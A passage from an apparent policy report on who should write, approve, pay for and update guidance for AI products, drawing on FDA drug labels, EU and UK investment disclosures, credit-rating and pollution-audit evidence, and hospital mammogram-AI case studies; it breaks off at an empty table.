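There is good evidence that patients struggle to understand the current documents, although they may not realize it. The Reagan-Udall Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the FDA's work, reports its research in *Opportunities for Improving Patient and Provider Engagement About Medication Information* (2025). In a national poll, 78 percent of respondents found it easy to locate and understand the important information they received with their prescriptions, but only 36 percent found the information on drug interactions clear. In focus groups, 21 patients rated their own understanding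 at 4 out of 5, while ten health professionals rated their patients' understanding at 2.55. When the researchers then asked the patients to find specific facts in the information for their own medicines, many missed important details. One discovered that the sheet warned against a food they had been eating. Another had learned about an interaction from ChatGPT, and the doctor admitted it was a mistake not to have mentioned it.

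These groups were small, and the research didn't separate private leaflets from approved ones. It still gives reason not to judge any guidance by asking readers whether they found it clear.

Patients in the research wanted pictures, such as a sun or a moon for the time of day. The FDA's proposal would bar manufacturers from using icons or pictograms because readers might misinterpret them, according to the agency's summary, FDA's *Medication Guide*. Both positions are reasonable, and the way to choose between them is to test both versions on patients.

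The rule is not yet in force. The FDA received more than 57,000 comments on it. The *Regulatory Agenda* (2025) of HHS, the FDA's parent department, classed the rule as a long-term action and gave July 2026 as the expected date of the final version. In August, *This Week at FDA* (Craven, 2026) reported that the department's new agenda had moved it to the final-rule stage, which means that the FDA intends to finish it. In early September the rule was not on the list of pending FDA items at OIRA, the White House office that reviews important federal rules before publication, and there was no sign of a final version by early December. *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* (Eglovitch, 2026) points out that agencies often miss the dates in these agendas, sometimes by years. If the FDA issues the rule, manufacturers will have up to five years to produce pages for the oldest drugs.

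### Was the author to blame?

The private leaflets had independent authors, but they also differed from the FDA-approved documents in other ways. Their poor quality is therefore not enough reason to give the job of writing leaflets back to the manufacturers.

| | Inserts and Medication Guides | Private leaflets |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Manufacturer | Publisher with no input from the manufacturer |
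| Access to trial data | Full | Whatever was public |
| Content and format | Set by regulation | Chosen by the publisher |
| Approver | FDA | None |

Any of the last three rows could explain the poor results. A publisher that knew everything the manufacturer knew, filled in a fixed form and needed the FDA's approval might have done at least as well as the manufacturer. The three studies can't rule this out, because they assessed only the private leaflets. A fair test would have assessed the manufacturers' inserts in the same way.

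The lack of data probably mattered less than the lack of a required format and an approver. The leaflets did worst on contraindications, which publishers could have copied from each drug's public prescribing information. If regulations had required a heading for contraindications, any omission would have been obvious, and an approver could have refused the leaflet.

The private leaflets did well on neutrality, which is the main reason for wanting an independent author. In 1999, 87 percent of prescriptions came with a leaflet, and 81 percent came with one that the expert panel considered unbiased in content and tone, so about 93 percent of the leaflets passed. We don't know how the manufacturers' inserts would have scored.

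There is also little evidence that the approved documents served patients well. At a public hearing in 2007, speakers urged the FDA to make Medication Guides easier to read and complained that the program was cumbersome. The FDA justifies the new page by saying that the existing set of documents, including its own, has sometimes been duplicative, incomplete, conflicting or hard to understand.

The FDA's proposal would exempt most manufacturers of preventive vaccines, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a government health agency, already provides information statements for patients who receive vaccines. The FDA judged that this system meets the goal of the new page, which shows that it does not think patient information has to come from the manufacturer. This judgment is an opinion rather than the result of a test, and although the CDC does not sell vaccines, it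 has an interest of its own because it promotes vaccination.

### The Drug Facts Box

The Drug Facts Box, created by Dartmouth doctors Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, is the best example of what independent authors can do with good data. It is a one-page table that compares benefits and side effects between people who took a drug and people who took a placebo.

In *Lost in Transmission* (2009), Schwartz and Woloshin explain why they thought it was necessary. The label of the sleeping pill Lunesta stated that the drug worked better than a placebo, but not how much better. That information was on page 306 of the FDA's 403-page review of the drug. In the largest long trial, people on Lunesta fell asleep 15 minutes sooner on average than people on a placebo, and slept 37 minutes longer. The manufacturer had written the label, and the FDA had approved it, without the fact a patient might most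 want to know. Schwartz and Woloshin could supply it because the FDA had published its review.

They tested the box in two randomized trials with about 450 American adults in total, reported in *Using a Drug Facts Box to Communicate Drug Benefits and Harms* (2009). All participants saw real advertisements for two drugs, but some saw Drug Facts Boxes in place of the small print. In the trial on heartburn drugs, 68 percent of the people with boxes chose the more effective drug, compared with 31 percent of the others. In the trial on drugs that prevent heart disease, 72 percent of the people with boxes correctly stated how much a statin reduced the risk, compared with 9 percent of the others. Most of the people without boxes overestimated the benefit at least tenfold.

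These effects are very large, but the participants were answering questions about drugs rather than deciding what to take, and the people who designed the box also ran the trials. The trials compared the box with the small print in advertisements, which is a low standard. Most importantly, they compared two formats, not two kinds of author. They show that outsiders can write excellent guidance once a regulator has made the data public, but a manufacturer that had to fill in the same table from the same data might produce an equally clear box.

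An FDA advisory committee backed the box in February 2009, and the Affordable Care Act of 2010 required the health department to decide whether such summaries would improve decisions. In 2011 the department told Congress that it needed at least three more years for research. The FDA has never required the box. It tested a page in an "over-the-counter" style for its own proposal, but that design follows the Drug Facts panel on nonprescription medicines, which differs from the box despite the similar name. None of the four headings in the 2023 proposal covers how well the drug works.

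The official reason for the delay was the need for more research, but after so many years that is hard to accept as the whole explanation. Adding the box would still be difficult, because someone has to choose which trial and which outcomes to include, and that choice can make the drug look good or bad. A drug with five approved uses may need five boxes. The FDA would have to defend each of these choices against a manufacturer with a lot of money at stake.

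The placebo column would be worth copying for AI products. A user who learns that a chatbot gives bad advice on 5 percent of questions about rashes still doesn't know whether to use it, because that depends on how often people go wrong when they search the web or ask a friend. Almost none of the AI guidance discussed so far includes this comparison.

### Proposals to label AI like a drug

Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT and Elaine Nsoesie of Boston University have proposed "responsible use" labels for AI in health care, modeled on prescription labels. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Ghassemi says a label should state when, where and how a model is meant to be used. A hospital should be able to see, for example, whether the training data came from before or after the Covid-19 pandemic, when medical practice was very different. It should also be able to see where the data came from, since models often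 do worse in a new location.

The labels would borrow headings from drug labels, such as approved usage, ingredients, side effects and completed studies. For flexible generative models, Ghassemi puts more weight on separating approved from unapproved uses. Suppose a developer has tested a model that reads doctors' notes and suggests billing codes. On the label, the developer could disclose that the model tends to overbill for certain conditions. The developer would also warn hospitals not to use it to decide who gets referred to a specialist, even though it would produce an answer if asked.

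Ghassemi wants developers and deployers to write the first version, and wants someone to validate the claims before anyone uses the model on people. This is close to the arrangement for drugs, but usefully adds the deployer, who knows the local patients. Ghassemi is less definite about who would approve the draft, and suggests that many agencies in the US health department could be involved. A vendor needs to know which agency can refuse its draft. If nobody can, "approved usage" will be no more than the statement of intended use that vendors already write.

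Ghassemi also expects labels to improve the models, because a developer that has to disclose training a model only on conversations with men may decide to collect better data. This is plausible, but it works only if customers read the label or the approver objects.

The law professor Sara Gerke prefers the food label as a model. *"Nutrition Facts Labels" for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices* (Gerke, 2023) begins with an imaginary Black patient whose dermatologist uses a new AI tool to look for skin cancer. The tool misses an early melanoma because its developer trained it mainly on images of white skin. Neither the doctor nor the patient could have known this, because the labeling didn't describe the training images. Gerke proposes labels with eleven kinds of information for every AI medical device, including its intended use, performance, data details and limitations.

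Manufacturers of medical devices already have to write the labeling, so the proposal would mainly change what they must include. A fixed list of this kind would address one weakness of the private leaflets. It would also have helped the dermatologist in the story if the label had reported results for dark skin separately. A breakdown of the training images alone would give reason to worry about the tool but would not show how often it fails.

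Gerke wants the label to be "dynamic" for systems that keep learning after release, so that it changes when the system does. This solves a problem that drug labels rarely have, but it makes approval harder. If a tool's sensitivity falls from 92 to 85 percent in a month, the label should show the new figure immediately, without waiting for an official to read it. The regulator would have to approve the manufacturer's method of measuring sensitivity, then check from time to time that the manufacturer follows it. Approving the method would not be enough for advice based on the figure. At 92 percent, the label might include advice that a negative result needs no second look, and at 85 percent that advice could be dangerous even if the figure is up to date.

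Gerke also asks when disclosure should not excuse a badly designed device. A frank label on the skin cancer tool would have protected the patient only if the dermatologist had read it and decided not to use the tool. If a tool fails on a large share of the people it will be used on, the right response may be to keep it off the market.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A drug label can remain accurate for years because the drug stays the same. A metoclopramide tablet made this year contains the same substance as one made in 1990, so old trials still apply to it, and a generic can share the brand's label. Our knowledge of a drug is mostly what changes, whereas an AI product itself changes. ChatGPT Health was running on newer models within six months of Mount Sinai's test. The FDA can need three months to order a new warning for a drug. If a regulator took that long with an AI product,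 the vendor might already have replaced the version the warning described.

A drug also has a list of approved uses, and the manufacturer has to support each one with evidence. A general chatbot has no such list, and people ask it about rashes, leases and pensions. Drugs have a milder form of this problem, because doctors may legally prescribe them off-label, meaning for uses the FDA has not approved. *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) estimated that about 21 percent of prescriptions for common drugs in 2001 were off-label, most of them with little or no scientific support. The label gives little help with off-label uses because the manufacturer wrote it for the approved ones, and nearly every use of a general chatbot would be off-label.

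The third difference is that drugs must go through trials before sale. This matters more than the approval of the wording, because the trial results let the FDA dispute a manufacturer's claims. No law requires the vendor of a general chatbot to test it on chest pain before release. Without such a law, a regulator that approved chatbot guidance could correct the grammar and remove promotional language, but it could not tell whether "reliable for common symptoms" was true.

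Supplying the missing evidence would be a large job. Testing one task against the shop's threshold of 0.5 percent took about 600 graded answers. For 200 common tasks, somebody would have to grade 120,000 answers, and do it again after each major update. Ten tasks on which errors can kill or ruin people would need 6,000, which is realistic for a company with millions of users. An approver could start with those ten tasks and require the vendor to state plainly that nobody has checked its guidance on any other task.

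Finally, a prescription drug normally reaches the patient through a doctor and a pharmacist. Much of the label's technical detail is acceptable because they can interpret it. The woman with chest pain has no one to interpret guidance about ChatGPT for her, so a text as technical as the prescribing information would be of little use to her even if every figure in it were right.

Some AI products are much more like drugs than others. A tool that checks brain scans for bleeding has one main use, a radiologist reads its output, and the hospital can refuse to install a new version until someone has tested it. A manufacturer could write a label for that tool from trial results, and a regulator could check the label against those results. The same hospital may also give its staff a general chatbot, and a label written the same way would be out of date or have no information on most of what they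 ask it.

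## Learn from financial disclosure and from who pays credit raters and auditors

The FDA reads and approves the label of every new drug, which takes a large staff. The European Union chose a cheaper arrangement for many investment products. It sets the disclosure's layout, headings and formulas, and the firm that created the product fills in the numbers, usually without anyone approving the result. Finance and environmental regulation also have long experience with outside experts who are paid by the companies they assess, as AI testers might be paid by vendors.

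### The EU's key information document

Since January 2018, firms have had to publish a key information document for each packaged retail and insurance-based investment product (PRIIP) they offer to ordinary investors. These products, which include many funds and some insurance policies, have returns that depend on other assets. The document can be at most three pages long and must cover the product's risks, costs and possible returns. Every firm uses the same form, so investors can compare products.

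Possible returns were the hardest part to standardize. The original rules required four scenarios: stress, unfavorable, moderate and favorable. According to the European Supervisory Authorities' *Joint ESA supervisory statement concerning the performance scenarios in the PRIIPs KID* (2019), firms generally used the product's returns over the previous five years to estimate the range of results an investor might get. They reported the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of that range as the unfavorable, moderate and favorable scenarios. Only one outcome in ten would fall below the 10th percentile. The stress scenario came from a different model.

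Five years is a short time in financial markets. Suppose a fund has grown by 10 percent a year during a boom, but its long-run rate is 5 percent. The moderate scenario would show €10,000 growing to about €16,100 in five years (10,000 × 1.10⁵). At the long-run rate, it would grow to about €12,800 (10,000 × 1.05⁵).

The other scenarios are wrong too. If the fund's yearly results typically deviate by 15 percent from their average, a simple version of the model puts the 10th and 90th percentiles at the middle result divided and multiplied by about 1.54. Before costs, the document would have shown the figures in the middle column:

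| Scenario | Based on the boom | Based on the long-run rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unfavorable | €10,500 | €8,300 |
| Moderate | €16,100 | €12,800 |
| Favorable | €24,800 | €19,600 |

The top row contains the most serious error. An investor would read that even an unfavorable result would leave her with a small profit, but at the long-run rate she would lose €1,700. After a crash, the same formula would make a sound fund look hopeless.

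A firm could publish a misleading figure without lying, just by following the formula exactly, and it would have broken the rules by substituting a more realistic one. The error probably did more harm to people deciding whether to invest at all than to people choosing between two similar funds, because the boom inflated both funds' figures.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) acknowledged early on, in its *Statement on communications in relation to PRIIPs*, that the scenarios might be too optimistic for "a minority" of products, and it allowed firms to add explanations. By February 2019 the European Supervisory Authorities, three EU bodies that oversee banks, insurers and securities markets, had accepted that the concern applied to a wide range of products. They recommended a warning that the scenarios were only an indication based on recent returns and that actual returns could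 be lower, but they didn't want firms to encourage investors to disregard the document. Investors therefore got a doubtful number with a warning, much as users do when an AI vendor advertises an accuracy figure and adds that its chatbot can make mistakes.

The EU changed the formula from January 2023, five years after the first documents appeared. For most funds, firms now use at least ten years of data to calculate what investors would have earned in each holding period of the recommended length, and they report the worst, median and best results. A longer record is more likely to include a bad spell, though ten good years in a row would still give misleading results.

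In their *Call for advice on PRIIPs* (2022), the European Supervisory Authorities went further and recommended that the law stop requiring scenarios for every product and ask instead for "appropriate information on performance". They also wanted the law to recognize that making documents comparable can make them harder to understand, and that understanding should come first. Linklaters' *EU Retail Investment Strategy* describes a later plan to add a "Product at a glance" section. That plan was not yet in force in November 2026, when the European Parliament unexpectedly voted down new investor-protection rules from the same reform, as Rhein-Zeitung's *EU-Parlament stimmt gegen neue Schutzregeln für Kleinanleger* (2026) reports.

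A regulator that set one formula for chatbots' error rates could make the same kind of mistake. It might tell every vendor to test its chatbot on textbook emergencies. A vendor could then honestly report an excellent score for a product that recognized every textbook stroke but underestimated worsening asthma, as ChatGPT Health did in January 2026. The vendor would need permission to publish the asthma result beside the official score, and the regulator would need to be able to change the test faster than the EU could change its formula.

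### Britain's product summary

Britain kept the EU document after Brexit but is now replacing it with a looser design. Under the FCA's *Supporting informed decision making* (2025), firms have been able to use a new "product summary" since April 6, 2026, and the rules come fully into force on June 8, 2027. The FCA's reason is that consumers usually don't read the old documents, which most participants in its tests found unengaging.

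The firm that creates the investment designs the summary, chooses the wording and can add anything it thinks will help. The FCA sets no template or page limit, but it does fix how firms calculate the figures that investors are most likely to compare:

- The headline cost is the ongoing cost of the product, as a percentage and in pounds and pence.
- A risk and return score from 1 to 10 depends mainly on how much the product's returns have varied over ten years.
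- A graph traces what £10,000 would have become over the past ten years, or over the product's life if it is younger.

Firms also have some freedom over the risk score, and several respondents to the FCA's consultation feared that firms would use this freedom to make products look safer. The final rules make this difficult. A firm must raise the score if the calculation misses a significant risk, but may lower it only in limited cases, such as when the product protects at least 90 percent of the investor's money. Drug manufacturers follow a similar rule when they change a warning.

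The product's creator is solely responsible for preparing and maintaining the summary, according to Linklaters' *The FCA finalises the CCI disclosure framework*. The FCA first proposed letting distributors, such as advisers and online platforms, edit the summary or write their own. Most respondents objected. Distributors worried about liability, product creators didn't want to check other people's versions, and both doubted that anyone could reliably tell changes in presentation from changes in substance. Distributors must now pass on the summary unchanged, but they can pick out the main points and add explanations in their own material.

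This division makes sense for AI products too, except that a hospital has its own facts to add to a vendor's text, whereas an investment platform seldom has anything to add to what a fund's manager knows. If the hospital adds its facts separately and can't rewrite the vendor's part, everyone knows who is responsible for each statement.

| | EU key information document | British product summary |
|---|---|---|
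| Who designs it | The regulator | The firm |
| What is standardized | Layout, headings and formulas | Methods for costs, risk and past performance |
| Information on returns | Scenarios for the future | Graph of past results |
| Main gain | Easy comparison, and certainty about what complies | Clearer explanations, which firms can test and improve |
| Main loss | A fault in a formula affects every document that uses it | Harder comparison, and less certainty about what complies |

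Some respondents warned the FCA that summaries with different contents and appearances would be hard to compare. In International Adviser's *FCA consults on simplifying investment disclosure regime*, Julia Sage-Bell of PIMFA, which represents wealth managers and financial advisers, made a similar point about related proposals on investment costs. Freshfields' *FCA publishes its final rules for Consumer Composite Investments* notes that firms no longer have a clear safe harbour, a set of steps that guarantees compliance. The law firm expects some of them to see the new freedom as extra regulatory risk. A nervous firm may respond by adding warnings, which could make the summary as long as the document it replaced.

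The FCA also has its own aim, which is to get more people to invest. It says product information shouldn't deter them by overemphasizing the risks. This may be good policy, since people who keep all their savings in cash can lose money to inflation. But a regulator with a duty to promote an industry has some reason to prefer reassuring text. An AI regulator would too, if its government had told it to encourage the use of AI.

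It is too early to know whether investors will understand the new summaries better. The FCA plans to monitor how readable they are and how well investors understand them. Neither the British nor the EU arrangement assigns the writing to anyone independent of the firm.

### Who pays for a credit rating

Credit rating agencies are formally independent of the companies they rate. A rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors used to pay for these opinions, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. Between those dates, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds, with issuers paying Moody's and investors paying S&P.

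Jiang, Stanford and Xie, in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P changed who paid for its ratings, Moody's rated the same bonds higher on average. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. They rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, which lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

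S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greatest, because they probably brought in higher fees or their issuers had more to gain from a better rating. A general improvement in the economy can't explain the result, since the researchers compared ratings of the same bond.

But a higher rating may still be accurate. A company that pays for a rating also has a contract with the agency, and may show it plans and accounts that outsiders never see. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) tests this explanation on the same change. Companies that received more optimistic ratings from agencies paid by issuers went on to earn higher profits. After the switch, these agencies also became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors. If this explanation is right, ratings rose at least partly because the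 agencies had learned good news.

Both explanations could be right. An agency might learn more about all its clients and also favor the ones that pay most. The pattern Jiang and colleagues found is harder to explain by information alone, although companies that pay higher fees may also share more with the agency.

In more recent data, neither way of paying clearly produces better ratings. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compares three agencies paid by issuers with one paid by investors, Egan-Jones. S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while Fitch's were less strict and had similar or lower accuracy. Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often but was also more likely to reverse them. Because the study includes only one investor-paid agency, the differences may reflect how good each company is rather than who pays it. Investors also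 have a stake in the ratings, since those who already hold a bond can lose money when an agency downgrades it.

This evidence suggests that a paying client can bias a judgment in its favor, and that close contact with the client can make the judgment better informed. An AI tester could get that contact without being paid by the vendor if a law or purchase contract required the vendor to open its records. Still, the evidence doesn't justify a rule that a tester must never take a vendor's money.

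### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to appoint and pay an independent assessor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report the results to the plant and the state regulator.

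Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind of plant, cost around 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different auditing system on 473 plants. During 2009 and 2010, 233 randomly chosen plants went through four changes to their auditing, while the rest continued to hire their own auditors.

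1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool, which the researchers had raised, paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

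Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some of the plants that had chosen their own auditors. Those auditors had reported 93 percent of readings for particles in boiler smoke as within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59 percent above it. The auditors' figures were bunched just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they too reported more pollution at the plants in the new one. This means the new incentives made firms more truthful, and the researchers had not simply recruited more honest auditors.

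Plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made the cuts, probably because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The 0.21 estimate depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. It falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers limit the influence of the highest readings.

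The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Some other evidence helps a little.

| Change | How it could have helped | Evidence of a separate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A plant can't look for a lenient auditor | None |
| Fixed fee from a pool | Pay covers real measurements and doesn't depend on pleasing the plant | None, and an auditor could keep a higher fee and still invent the readings |
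| Repeat measurements | An auditor who invents readings may get caught | Tentative: auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked became more accurate at plants under the old system too |
| Bonus for accuracy | Being right pays better | Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, but something else could have changed at the same time |

Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, for example, a strict auditor would lose business, however often someone checked the readings. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee were too low to pay for the laboratory.

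A second experiment suggests that more inspections alone do little to reduce pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues' companion report *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013) gives preliminary results for plants where the regulator raised its own inspections from roughly two to four a year. Inspectors found more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly.

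This evidence should be applied to AI with care. The experiment lasted two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors. A chatbot's answers are also harder to check than a chimney's emissions, which two teams can measure with the same instrument. Two lawyers may disagree about whether an answer on an eviction notice is wrong. The plants also cleaned up because they expected the regulator to punish them. A vendor has little reason to improve its chatbot after a bad report unless customers or a regulator act on the report.

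### Why it isn't enough to disclose a conflict

Disclosing a conflict of interest is much easier than removing it. A tester can print "the vendor paid for this study" at the top of the page and leave readers to adjust for any bias, but experiments suggest that readers don't adjust enough.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar. The estimators saw the jar briefly from a distance and earned more for accurate estimates. Each received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar more closely.

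When advisers also earned more for accurate estimates, they suggested about $16 on average and the estimators settled on about $14. When advisers earned more for high estimates and nobody told the estimators, the advisers suggested about $20 and the estimators settled on about $17. When the estimators were told, the advisers suggested about $24 and the estimators settled on about $18.

The disclosure made people more skeptical, and they took $6 off the suggestion instead of $3. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4, so the estimates still went up. The estimators earned less with the disclosure. Cain and colleagues think advisers exaggerated more partly because they expected people to discount the advice, and partly because they felt that giving fair warning entitled them to exaggerate.

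Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make face-to-face advice harder to refuse. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people who learned of an adviser's conflict trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would have looked like an accusation or like denying the adviser a reward. The pressure eased when someone else disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later.

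Most people read AI guidance alone, so this social pressure probably matters little for a web page, though it could matter when a salesperson explains a product to a clinic. The coin experiment is more relevant because someone writing a web page can exaggerate just as the advisers did. But the advisers were strangers in a laboratory with no reputation to protect, so people who write real guidance may behave better.

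Disclosure can also lead advisers to avoid conflicts of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict. More of them declined when they had to disclose it, and their advice improved. A tester that would have to publish every payment from a vendor may likewise refuse the money, but only if it has another source of income.

### Rules for appointing and paying an independent author

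Nobody has tested rules for paying the people who write AI guidance. The rules below are inferences from bond ratings, pollution audits and small laboratory experiments, and may not all apply here.

1. **Don't let the vendor choose the tester.** A regulator or a group of buyers can draw one at random from a list of qualified testers. This follows the Gujarat experiment, though a random draw achieves less if only three organizations can do the work and all three hope to sell the vendor something else. The choice matters even when no money changes hands. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but Anthropic still decided whether to let it in.
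2. **Appoint the tester for a fixed term.** Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, and an AI product with many versions probably qualifies. The vendor should have no power to end the appointment or renew it.
3. **Pay from a common pool, and fix the fee before the test.** The fee has to cover the work. If an expert charges $10 to grade an answer, 600 answers cost $6,000, and a tester that offers to do the job for $2,000 is probably not going to grade them all. A fee that the tester receives whatever the result also removes one way for a vendor to punish bad news. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with credit rating agencies that required payment upfront.
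4. **Have someone else repeat part of the work.** Suppose a second tester regrades a random fifth of the 600 answers. If the first tester had passed 30 wrong answers, the chance that the second would see none of them is about one in 1,000. If the first had passed only six, the chance is about one in four. Regrading a fifth is therefore good at exposing a careless tester but not at finding a few mistakes.
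5. **Reward accuracy, not severity.** Part of the fee can depend on how closely the tester's grades match the second tester's. A bonus for each fault found would replace a bias in the vendor's favor with one against it. Experts should agree on what counts as a wrong answer before the grading starts, or the bonus will partly reward luck.
6. **Make the vendor share its records whoever pays.** The dispute over credit ratings suggests that a judge cut off from a company may be less biased but also less well informed. A law or a purchase contract should therefore impose the duty to share.
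7. **Restrict other business between the tester and the vendor.** American law already limits the other services that financial auditors can sell to the companies they audit. For AI, the limits should also cover consulting, shares of sales revenue and job offers to the people doing the testing.
8. **Publish who paid, but don't treat this as a safeguard.** After the coin experiment, it would be unwise to rely on readers to correct for a conflict. The body that runs the pool should publish the information, so that it doesn't depend on the tester's own account.

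Buyers could try most of this without waiting for a regulator. If 20 hospitals each paid $3,600 into a pool, they would have $72,000. At $10 an answer, that would pay for 600 graded answers on each of ten tasks, and for a second tester to regrade a fifth of them. They would also have to pay someone to write the questions and run the pool. The hospitals could refuse to buy the product unless the vendor cooperated. A pool for people who use chatbots at home would need public money, donations or a law that made vendors contribute.

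## Assign the authors, test the text and keep it current

Besides paying for outside tests, the arrangement needs someone to write each part of the guidance, someone with the power to reject it, and someone to correct it when the product changes. Nobody has tested the following procedure as a whole, though most of its steps address a known failure.

1. List the tasks people will use the product for, and sort them by the worst likely result of an error that nobody catches.
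2. For each task, separate the facts about the product, the facts about the place where people use it, and the advice that follows from both.
3. Choose as writer whoever has the facts.
4. Choose an approver who can see the evidence, can refuse the text, and doesn't earn more when people use the product more.
5. Choose a payer. Writers can usually bear their own costs, but outside testers need a fixed fee from a fund the vendor doesn't control.
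6. Name a person who must update the part, preferably the one who will hear of a change first, and name a deputy.
7. Give one editor the job of making all the parts agree.

Stakes are low if an error wastes a few minutes or dollars and the user can undo it. They are medium if it causes a serious loss of money or work but someone can repair the damage. They are high if it can kill or injure someone, or make them lose their home or freedom. People can use one chatbot for tasks at all three levels.

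| | Low stakes | Medium stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Rewording an email | Summarizing a supplier's contract | Deciding whether chest pain can wait |
| Writer of the product facts | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor, with its records open to a tester |
| Writer of the advice | Vendor | Deployer | Deployer's experts, or an independent panel if there is no deployer |
| Approver | Nobody | Someone at the deployer who didn't choose the product | Regulator or other outside body |
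| Payer | Vendor | Deployer | Common pool for the outside tests |
| Updater | Vendor | Named employee of the deployer | Named person for each part, with a duty on the vendor to announce changes |

When the stakes are low, the vendor can write the guidance alone, because an approver would add cost and delay without preventing much harm. Someone who asks a chatbot to reword an email will usually notice a bad result before sending it.

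At medium stakes, the deployer should write the advice, because it bears much of the loss and can measure that loss. The people who bought the product shouldn't approve the text, since they may not want to admit they chose badly. Few regulators have the staff to read guidance on contract summaries.

When a task has high stakes, outside approval is worth the delay because the people who could be harmed often had no part in choosing the product. Until the approver accepts the guidance, users should check every answer or not use the product for that task.

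### A mammogram-reading tool sold to hospitals

A hospital can test a product, set rules for its staff and often refuse an update. Its patients can't do any of this, so the hospital has to write part of the guidance.

| Part | Writer | Approver | Payer | Updater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers and false alarms, by version and X-ray machine | Vendor | Regulator, such as the FDA | Vendor, and a pool of hospitals for outside tests | Vendor's head of regulatory affairs |
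| Local threshold and results | Hospital's imaging physicist | Hospital's AI committee | Hospital | The same physicist |
| What to do with a high or low score | Breast radiologists | AI committee, including people who don't read scans | Hospital | Lead breast radiologist |

The hospital's own part matters because the same software can perform differently on different machines. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial tool on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening program with three types of machine. The tool scores each mammogram, and the researchers set a threshold above which it would flag the image as suspicious.

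With one threshold for all the machines, the tool flagged 23.5 percent of mammograms from the Siemens machine but only 5 percent of those from the Philips machine. It caught about 91 percent of the cancers on the Siemens images but only 23 of 35 (66 percent) on the Philips images. Lowering the threshold for the Philips machine raised this to 27 of 35 (77 percent). That was still poor enough that Blum and colleagues suggested hospitals might have to stop using AI on some machines.

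Thirty-five cancers is a small sample, and the study simulated the tool making decisions alone, although the vendor sells it as an aid to radiologists. Still, a hospital with the Philips machine would have had no warning from a vendor's leaflet that gave a single sensitivity figure.

A threshold can also go out of date. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammogram reader at 12 London sites without letting it affect patients' care. The team, which included many Google researchers, had set the threshold using mammograms from about seven years earlier. At the two services that ran the sites, the tool would have recalled 11.3 and 12.3 percent of women for further tests, compared with 3.8 and 5.3 percent for the first human reader. The team adjusted the threshold after about two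 weeks, and the tool's recall rates fell to 6.7 and 10 percent.

Both of these problems showed up in the share of mammograms the tool flagged. A hospital can measure that share from the first day, without waiting to learn who has cancer, so this check should be within reach even for small hospitals that may worry they can't afford to test AI tools. *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025), a framework for radiology departments, recommends starting with offline tests on the hospital's own data, then running a limited trial.

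Measuring missed cancers is much harder. The London sites found 73 cancers in 9,266 screenings, so a hospital that screens 5,000 women a year would find about 40. If the tool caught 36 of them, its true sensitivity could be from about 77 to 96 percent. Sensitivity measurements should come from the vendor and from tests that many hospitals pay for together.

A hospital committee is a weak check on its own hospital's text, and an outside body may eventually help. Facilities that follow the American College of Radiology's AI recommendations can already earn the ARCH-AI designation, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR, SIIM approve AI practice parameter, launch Assess-AI registry*. AuntMinnie's *SIIM* mentions a formal accreditation program that the college's council is expected to approve in spring 2027. An accreditor could require hospitals to show their thresholds and flag rates.

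### A general chatbot asked for health advice

People who use a chatbot at home have no committee to test it, so an independent panel has to write for them the advice that a hospital would write for its own staff.

| Part | Writer | Approver | Payer | Updater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
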